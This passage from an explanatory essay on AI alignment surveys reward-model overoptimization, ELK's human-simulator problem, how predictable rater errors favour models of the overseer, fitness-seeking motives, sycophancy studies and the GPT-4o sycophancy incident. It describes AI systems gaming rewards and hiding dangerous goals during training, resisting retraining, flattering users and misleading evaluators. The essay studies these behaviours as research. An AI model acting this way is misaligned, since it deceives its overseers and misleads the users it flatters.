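The discussion so far has assumed a single rater with a single set of aims. In practice, developers pool many people's choices and usually fit one reward model to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater is or what instructions they followed.

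They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth 20. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2. But only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions it, and the comparisons don't record how strongly each user prefers one answer. The fitted reward for mentioning the grant is therefore about 1.39 lower than for leaving it out, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

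Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward modelling ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison against the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A further consequence, familiar from voting theory, is that raters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

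The damage depends on what the hidden context is. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Average value is also not always the right standard, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of power. But the problem does arise in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both sets of choices preferred it 25.1% of the time.

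They reduced this to 13.4% with a model that learned a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of that range. An answer that some raters would love and others would reject then gets a low score. The method detects disagreement among raters without identifying the cause, but someone still has to decide whose view should prevail.

Ordinary users' complaints have the same problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted negative feedback from real conversations and used an AI model to separate complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question from those that reflected one user's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. Only 47.9% were classified as applying to anyone. Training on the rest could teach a model being trained to treat one person's tastes as a general rule.

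### What optimisation does to an imperfect prediction

A reward model can predict raters well on typical answers and still be a poor guide once training searches for the answers it scores most highly. Measuring this with human raters would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

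They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed these curves:

- For best-of-*n* sampling, where the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: gold score = d(α − βd)
- For reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

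The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Both curves rise at first and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

For example, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, and that the proxy score equals *d*. In the experiments, proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to *d*. The values of α and β are invented, but the relation between *n* and *d* is real and comes from the KL divergence, which is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

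| Answers sampled | d | Predicted approval (proxy score) | True value (gold score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

As the number of samples increases from 150 to 22,000, predicted approval rises by half while true value falls by a quarter, so someone who watched only predicted approval would see steady improvement.

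Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Adding RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

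The "true value" in these experiments is the gold model's score, so the curves measure the gap between predicted and actual approval. Any gap between approval and the overseer's aims is additional. If the gold model had shared the payroll rater's blind spot, it would have scored the patch highly throughout.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and worked out how the result depends on the amount of data. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, ln *M* or *K*. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million, which doubles ln *M*, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Developers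 can therefore increase optimisation only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of ratings before they risk optimising for the proxy's mistakes.

### How extreme the errors can be

Noise in the reward model doesn't by itself explain why true value falls. Suppose predicted approval is true value plus independent noise, and that true value and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer with predicted approval 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points above average in true value, so higher predicted approval still indicates a better answer. Gao and colleagues concluded from the falling curves that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise is involved. One explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answers that were scarce in the reward model's training data.

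Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that much depends on how extreme the errors can be. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They distinguish light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, from heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are still rare but much more common.

Suppose one answer in a million contains a glitch that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. If training makes the glitch appear in one answer in a hundred, average predicted approval rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, because 99% of the answers are unchanged, so a KL penalty does little to discourage this. If the reward model's errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the one-in-a-million error is about 4.8 points. Making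 an error of that size appear in one answer in a hundred would add less than 0.05 points, and improving the answers would be a better way to raise the score.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high predicted approval with almost no KL divergence, yet their answers are no better than the starting model's. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without bound. Scores from the two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring about the errors. However, they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. For example, a confident tone might earn undeserved points mainly for wrong answers. They show that a KL penalty wouldn't rule out the policies in the heavy-tailed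 case, but they don't claim that training would necessarily find them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which maximising almost any fixed score for outcomes, including one fitted to human choices, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Less capable agents are safer. For example, a coding agent that acted at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle even to get a change accepted. Limiting an agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' curves.

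The proof assumes that the agent finds the highest-scoring policy and that nobody revises the score along the way. The result also doesn't cover scores assigned directly to actions, the kind Christiano proposed for approval-directed agents. Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

### Are ratings good enough in practice?

Training on ratings works better than these problems might suggest. Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone cannot explain this. A plausible further explanation is that a language model has already learned much about human aims before it is trained on ratings, from vast amounts of text in which people explain what they want and point out each other's mistakes. It may therefore have picked up the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. If a payroll manager approved the patch, such a model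 would assign a much higher probability to the manager having been careless than to the manager wanting staff to be underpaid. Ratings would then only have to help it select from a fairly small set of ordinary goals.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When asked to improve an answer without being told what was wrong, their larger model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors and the smaller one fixed 42.7%. In real conversations, the larger model resolved 70% of users' complaints without seeing them and the smaller one 26%, though human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring in that part of the study. The models, especially the larger one, could evidently predict much of what users wanted from the request and the faulty answer.

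Feedback still raised the success rates on planted errors, to 95.6% for the larger model and 77.9% for the smaller one. A model judging answers also finds it harder to recognise errors that it cannot fix unaided. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error by itself, but 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback to fix it. So where a model's expectations about people are wrong or incomplete, a judge built from the same model is less likely to correct them.

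The reply is therefore strongest for common requests, with moderate optimisation and raters who can see whether the work succeeded. A model can't infer from general knowledge of people that this company changed its overtime rule last year. Such knowledge doesn't prevent over-optimisation either, since Gao and colleagues began with pretrained language models and the gold score still fell after its peak. And a model that has learned that managers want correct pay has probably also learned that busy managers don't check pay slips, which is enough for an approval predictor to submit the patch.

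## When both strategies score equally well in training, which one does training produce?

If both strategies earn equal ratings, something other than the ratings must determine which one a model learns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores a simplified version of this problem.

### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part, the predictor, uses camera footage to predict what the camera would show if the system took a given series of actions. The system searches for a series whose predicted footage people would like. Many series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage.

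A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera may produce the same footage as a plan that protects the diamond. But the predictor must represent the trick somehow to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they know the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

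Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and answers with that.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
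| The diamond stays put | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" | None, because nobody can tell |

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into a human category such as "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator runs a copy of the human's reasoning on only the footage and the actions.

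The human simulator resembles the approval predictor in the payroll example, but it need not wish to please. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the problem, stresses that such a reporter may reason much as people do, without using what the predictor has computed. It then gets hard questions wrong because it can't work out the answers. This difference is in how the reporter is built, and it could exist in a system with no motives.

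### Attempts to favour the direct translator

ARC's researchers tested ideas with a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a conceivable case in which that training would produce a human simulator. A single plausible case defeats the proposal. The counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

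One proposal is to improve the labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool someone watching the footage, and then record what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets some of these cases wrong, while the direct translator gets them right. But suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could find, and the operator exploits one that the watcher forgot to check. A reporter could still match the operator's labels by simulating an ideal watcher who checks all hundred. It would fail only later, when the system exploits some effect in the camera's circuits that no human knows about.

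Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary can grow as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning doesn't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each large block and explain what they see in terms of moving objects. The human simulator must contain a description of how each object behaves, while the direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the objects consist of enough cells, the patterns take longer to describe than the behaviour, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

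In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that exploit the way different situations can produce the same footage. If the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, but the direct translator doesn't. Training could therefore add a regulariser (an extra term in the score) that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

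A reporter can earn this reward by randomising. Suppose a person watching the footage would think there was a 90% chance the diamond was safe. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise. Its answers then vary with the internal state but carry no information about where the diamond is. Randomising doesn't lower its training score, because people are sure of the answers in the training cases. Some entrants suggested rewarding the reporter only if its answers helped another AI system with some task. But a reporter could pass useful information to that system through its choice of words, without answering truthfully.

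Ordinary training might not produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained only on easy questions would learn to translate, because the predictor already models the situation. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### What wrong labels do

So far the training answers have all been correct. Suppose instead that the overseer labels 10,000 answers and gets 200 wrong in a predictable way, for example by always answering "safe" when a thief leaves a certain kind of glass replica. A model that predicts the overseer's labels learns this error and matches all 10,000, while a truthful model matches only 9,800, so training now favours the model that predicts the labels.

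If the 200 mistakes are instead random, and nothing about the question predicts them, the best guess about what the overseer will say is always the true answer. A model that predicts the overseer's answers therefore gives the true answer every time, and is marked wrong on the same 200 questions as the truthful model.

| Overseer's 200 errors | Labels matched by a truthful model | Labels matched by a model of the overseer |
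|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Random | 9,800 | 9,800 |

(A large network could also memorise the 200 random slips, but that would tell it nothing about what the overseer will say next.)

A preference for simpler models might offset the advantage of modelling the overseer. Training commonly scores a model on the probability it gives each recorded label, and the loss in bits is −log₂ of that probability. A truthful model that has no way of predicting which labels are wrong gets its lowest loss by giving the true answer a probability of 98%. Its total loss over the 10,000 answers is about 1,400 bits, while a perfect model of the overseer has a loss of zero. If training weighed simplicity in the same units, the truthful model would have to be at least 1,400 bits simpler for training to favour it, which is roughly the size of 180 characters of computer text.

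With a million labels and the same error rate, truthfulness would have to be about 140,000 bits simpler. More labels of the same quality therefore favour modelling the overseer more strongly, while any simplicity advantage of truthfulness stays the same size. Real training doesn't follow this bit count exactly, but more labels should still shift the balance in the same direction.

The model could also learn to answer truthfully except about glass replicas. This also matches all 10,000 labels, and it does much less harm than a general habit of predicting the overseer. It is probably the easier solution when the overseer makes only one kind of mistake. If the overseer makes hundreds of kinds of mistake for a few common reasons, such as haste and a liking for neat work, a model of the overseer may be simpler than a long list of exceptions.

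The raw error rate is thus a poor guide to the quality of training data. Fifty predictable errors would give a model of the overseer more of an advantage than five hundred random ones, which would give it none. Taking the majority view of several raters removes most random errors but can make predictable ones more common. If five raters each make independent mistakes 2% of the time, the majority is wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. But if a question misleads 70% of raters, the majority of five is wrong about 84% of the time.

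Christiano and colleagues suggest other remedies. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and recheck or discard the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour. If training already favoured the honest reporter and needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be harmless.

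Experiments support the distinction between random and predictable errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the probability the models assigned to the correct solution, as a share of the total for it and every possible wrong one. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 59%, though smaller models trained on the same data did not favor the correct solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, no model favored the correct solutions.

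In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54–57% when the errors were unpredictable and about 50% when they followed a single rule. It fell to 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined which error would appear and the models could learn the connection. Even then, where Krestnikov checked, the correct solution was more probable than the specific wrong solution the rule selected. Another consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, left a modest preference for the truth, so consistency alone doesn't explain the results. Because these models had no overseer to please, the results show only that training mostly didn't filter out predictable falsehoods.

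Image models can show a similar pattern. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training of deep learning-based echocardiography* (2026), a network learned to outline structures in heart ultrasound scans. Systematic labelling errors harmed it more than random ones, although it still performed well when labels were incomplete. *SIMIT* (2026) makes a related distinction for models that learn from their own output. Errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, whereas errors on questions a model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes.

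In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ARC report, applied the argument about wrong labels to whole AI systems. Wherever raters are mistaken or biased, an honest system gets a lower score than one that tells them what they want to hear. Training on human feedback therefore penalises honesty there, and repeatedly pushes the system towards working out how to score well. The argument is strong when raters' errors are common, predictable and varied. It is much weaker if the errors are rare, or if the system never tries the answers that would exploit them.

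### Which motives does training select?

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general framework called the behavioural selection model. Many computations inside a model influence what it does, and RL tends to strengthen the ones that lead to highly rewarded actions. Any motive should therefore gain influence during training if the behaviour it causes gets reinforced.

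The payroll example shows how little this narrows the possibilities. The repair scores 6, while the patch scores 8, or 1 if the overseer runs the extra test. The table assumes that each system correctly predicts whether the overseer will run the test.

| What the system wants | Rating with the test | Rating without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pay in this task | 6 | 6 |
| A high rating | 6 | 8 |
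| Long-term power, for which it must first do well in training | 6 | 8 |
| To help people in the long run, for which it must first do well in training | 6 | 8 |

Training favours none of the four when the test is included, but without the test it favours the three that submit the patch. One of those has a hidden and dangerous goal, and another hides its intentions during training to preserve its good values. A patchwork of narrow habits, such as "make error messages disappear", could score just as well. A model that simply wants pay to be correct scores worse, because the rating is wrong.

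Developers' tests also select among models. If developers discard models that visibly chase rewards, a model with a hidden goal may still pass because it behaves well in order to be released.

When several motives score equally well, other factors determine which one training produces. Training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere over many separate habits, because the goal is reinforced in more situations, but habits are faster to execute, which could favour them instead. Some people argue that hidden long-term goals are likely because there are so many possible ones, and almost any of them would motivate good behaviour in training. Critics reply that the number of such goals is weak evidence unless we know which ones a neural network learns easily.

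In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that a system with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning, along the lines of "score well for now, because it will help later". Training never exercises the part of this reasoning that determines when to stop scoring well, so that part may disappear, leaving a system that aims only to score well.

Mallen also argues that reward is only one of several things such a system might want. Fitness-seekers, as he calls the wider group, want their own motives to keep influencing the AI's behaviour after training, or want something that closely causes this, such as reward. He describes three types. One wants the highest reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants the highest return for its current action:

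Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If an episode has two actions and the agent gets 5 for the first and 2 for the second, the episode's total reward is 7, but the second action's return is 2. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, the two types behave identically.

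The remaining type seeks influence in deployment, even if that means less reward. Suppose developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model accepts, while an influence-seeking model declines because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it. Mallen takes all three types seriously because each has a simple goal that works throughout training, so any argument that makes reward-seeking plausible makes the others plausible too. He doesn't claim that fitness-seekers are certain to appear.

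### When would reward-seeking win?

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical toy model of when reward-seeking takes over. In each training environment (a type of task with its own way of scoring), the model reasons about the grader with probability p and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is:

Expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where s is its average reward when it thinks about the grader and l is its average reward when it doesn't. In the simplest form of RL, the pressure to think about the grader more often is proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l). This is tiny when the model rarely thinks about the grader, and zero when doing so brings no extra reward.

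For example, if p is 1%, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4, the pressure is about 0.002. The model practises its task-specific skills in 99% of its attempts, so l may catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes common. But if there are 100 such environments, and learning to think about the grader in one carries over fully to the others, the combined pressure is 100 times as great. Task-specific skills that don't carry over improve no faster than before. More varied training can therefore make reward-seeking more likely.

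In the toy model, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate rises as its starting probability falls. Each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the number needed by roughly the same factor. Simulations in which the environments differed from one another gave a similar result.

The toy model's answer depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked against real training. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way. It also assumes that thinking about the grader helps at the start and that the habit transfers at least as well as other skills. One commenter objected that reward-seeking might depend on task-specific skills, in which case the model would do better to improve those skills. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has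 nothing to do with seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the assumptions by training language models in environments where researchers can measure or set each quantity.

### The case for expecting good motives

Alex Turner, who criticised approval-directed agents, also argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". An RL algorithm uses rewards to adjust a model, but the model needn't represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. Suppose a model repairs the pay calculation because it detects that the code contradicts the overtime rule, and gets a high rating. Training strengthens the computations that led to the repair. If those were about code and overtime, similar computations become more likely in future. The model becomes a reward-seeker only if computations about reward were already helping to produce its successful actions.

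The order in which a model learns things therefore matters. By the time RL begins, a language model has already learned concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. If acting on those concepts earns nearly the maximum score, the model has little to gain by thinking about the grader, so s − l in the toy model is close to zero. A model may also never try an exploit that would have scored well, so training never reinforces it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect of this kind, in which the strategies a model starts with can determine the solution it ends up with.

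*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* suggests that an AI trained on a perfect set of questions and answers would learn to "just figure out the answer" rather than "predict what humans think", because figuring out the answer is simpler. To predict what humans think, the AI would have to do the reasoning that leads to the answer and also represent the human. The commentary acknowledges that this changes as human biases show up in the data.

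The argument is somewhat weaker for a pretrained model, which already knows something about how people judge things. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse this knowledge instead of building a model of humans from scratch. The pretrained model would then already contain much of what either solution needs, and it is hard to say in the abstract which is simpler.

Turner's argument seems right as a warning against assuming that RL always produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that RL never does. Højmark and colleagues note that partly trained versions of several leading models have, without any special prompting, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wants. Training can therefore sometimes reinforce such reasoning, which can earn a higher score than good intentions wherever the ratings are wrong.

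The points about equal scores and predictable labelling errors are matters of logic, but the other premises are empirical. They include claims about how many of the overseer's mistakes are predictable, whether models discover those mistakes, how well the habit of thinking about the grader transfers, and how strongly pretraining favours helpful intentions.

### Does the model still know the right answer?

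A model that learns to repeat its overseer's mistakes may still represent the truth internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's addition, for example, a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 such models, using eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

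They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out correct answers in Alice's prompts, and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best type scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the truth, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

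The probes worked best on the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth. This is a small-scale version of the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, because a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could fit its training data by learning to detect either the truth or the model's answer.

The results are encouraging, but the training was unusually likely to make the models retain the truth, because they needed it whenever Alice's name appeared. Training with an overseer who makes the same mistake every time creates no such need. Bob's errors also followed fairly simple rules, whereas real overseers' errors may be harder to separate from the truth.

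*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models without human labels. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where pretrained models are much better than people, human annotators were right 60% of the time. Models trained with this method were right 80% of the time, as often as models trained on the correct labels.

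The method can find only what already stands out to the model. It did no better than guessing when tested on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference had nothing to do with the model's existing idea of a good poem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that something other than truth may stand out more, without people being able to detect it. The model may learn some facts, such as last year's change to the overtime rule, only from the overseer, whose labels may also contain predictable mistakes.

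## What does sycophancy show about systems trained on human ratings?

A model can earn higher ratings by learning the predictable mistakes that raters make. Their preference for answers that agree with them is among the easiest to learn, because a question often reveals what the person asking it believes. Sycophancy has therefore become the best-studied case of real systems learning the wrong behavior from ratings.

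### How a slight preference grows

Suppose raters compare replies to people who have stated a mistaken belief, and 55% of them prefer the reply that agrees to the one that corrects the mistake. A well-fitted reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If λ is the weight on RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, all agreeing replies score alike, and so do all corrections, then the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

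Odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(reward gap / λ)

An assistant that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 34% of the time after it if λ is 1, 76% if λ is 0.1, and 96% if λ is 0.05. The raters are split 55/45 in all three cases, but training pushes the assistant towards whichever reply scores higher, so it doesn't reproduce that split.

Real replies differ in many other ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that whether training initially makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on whether the agreeing replies it would write before training score higher, on average, than its other replies. If the agreeing replies tend to be vaguer, for example, they may score lower, and the same training would make the assistant less sycophantic. Such reward gaps were common in the paper's experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration. The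 proposed remedy is to subtract just enough from the reward for agreement to stop sycophancy increasing, which is 0.2 in the example above. But users are often right, so someone would still have to decide which agreement to penalise.

### The first measurements

In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinions, followed by a question on politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's opinions. The team found that RLHF increased this tendency in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters, according to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). That paper found that the tendency also grew with size in Google's PaLM models, rising by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions and by another 10% up to 540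 billion.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five commercial and open assistants on more ordinary requests. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked. A wrong suggestion from the user, even a hesitant one, lowered one assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. When users replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

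Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings encouraged sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance of a rater preferring an answer by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

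The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and produced replies to a user who held each one. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers told a model to deceive and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. This is probably as much because they were fuller answers as because they agreed with the user. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

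Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the people who held the misconceptions, so flattery alone can't explain why they sometimes chose the other reply. They sometimes couldn't tell which reply was true.

Later data suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets. In each, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse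 values.

Much of this preference was reasonable, since the user was often right. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the result depends heavily on who does the rating and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. However, they did not train models on the data, and by the formula above, a small reward gap need not have a small effect.

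### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

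In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

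The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

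The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up was likely to pass. The testers who had doubts compared the model with OpenAI's written principles for how it should behave. The company's explanation of the cause is plausible, but it was an early assessment of several changes made at once. Neither account includes a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data.

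Feedback from users can still be valuable. The larger model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested resolved 70% of users' complaints without seeing them and 89% when it could see them. Developers can learn something about what a user was trying to do from a complaint that names a fault, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the reply was pleasant to read.

### What people think of sycophantic answers

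*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured both how people rated sycophantic replies and what the replies did to them. Participants considered hypothetical personal conflicts and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply from an AI. The paper's regression gives these estimates for one of the scenarios, with an AI that wrote in a less humanlike style:

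| Participants' rating | Non-sycophantic reply | Sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 4.19 | 5.01 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 3.47 | 5.55 |
| Likelihood of repairing the relationship | 5.15 | 3.81 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, both to perform well and to be moral. A developer who collected only the first two ratings would conclude that sycophancy had improved the product. The last two rows show larger effects, but thumbs-up buttons don't record them. The study measured intentions in imagined disputes, and a person who is in the right may have nothing to repair. Still, this is direct evidence that people can approve of an answer that leaves them less able to judge their own conduct.

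### Convincing people of wrong answers

Besides flattering raters, a model can win undeserved approval by making its wrong answers harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the first of two tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

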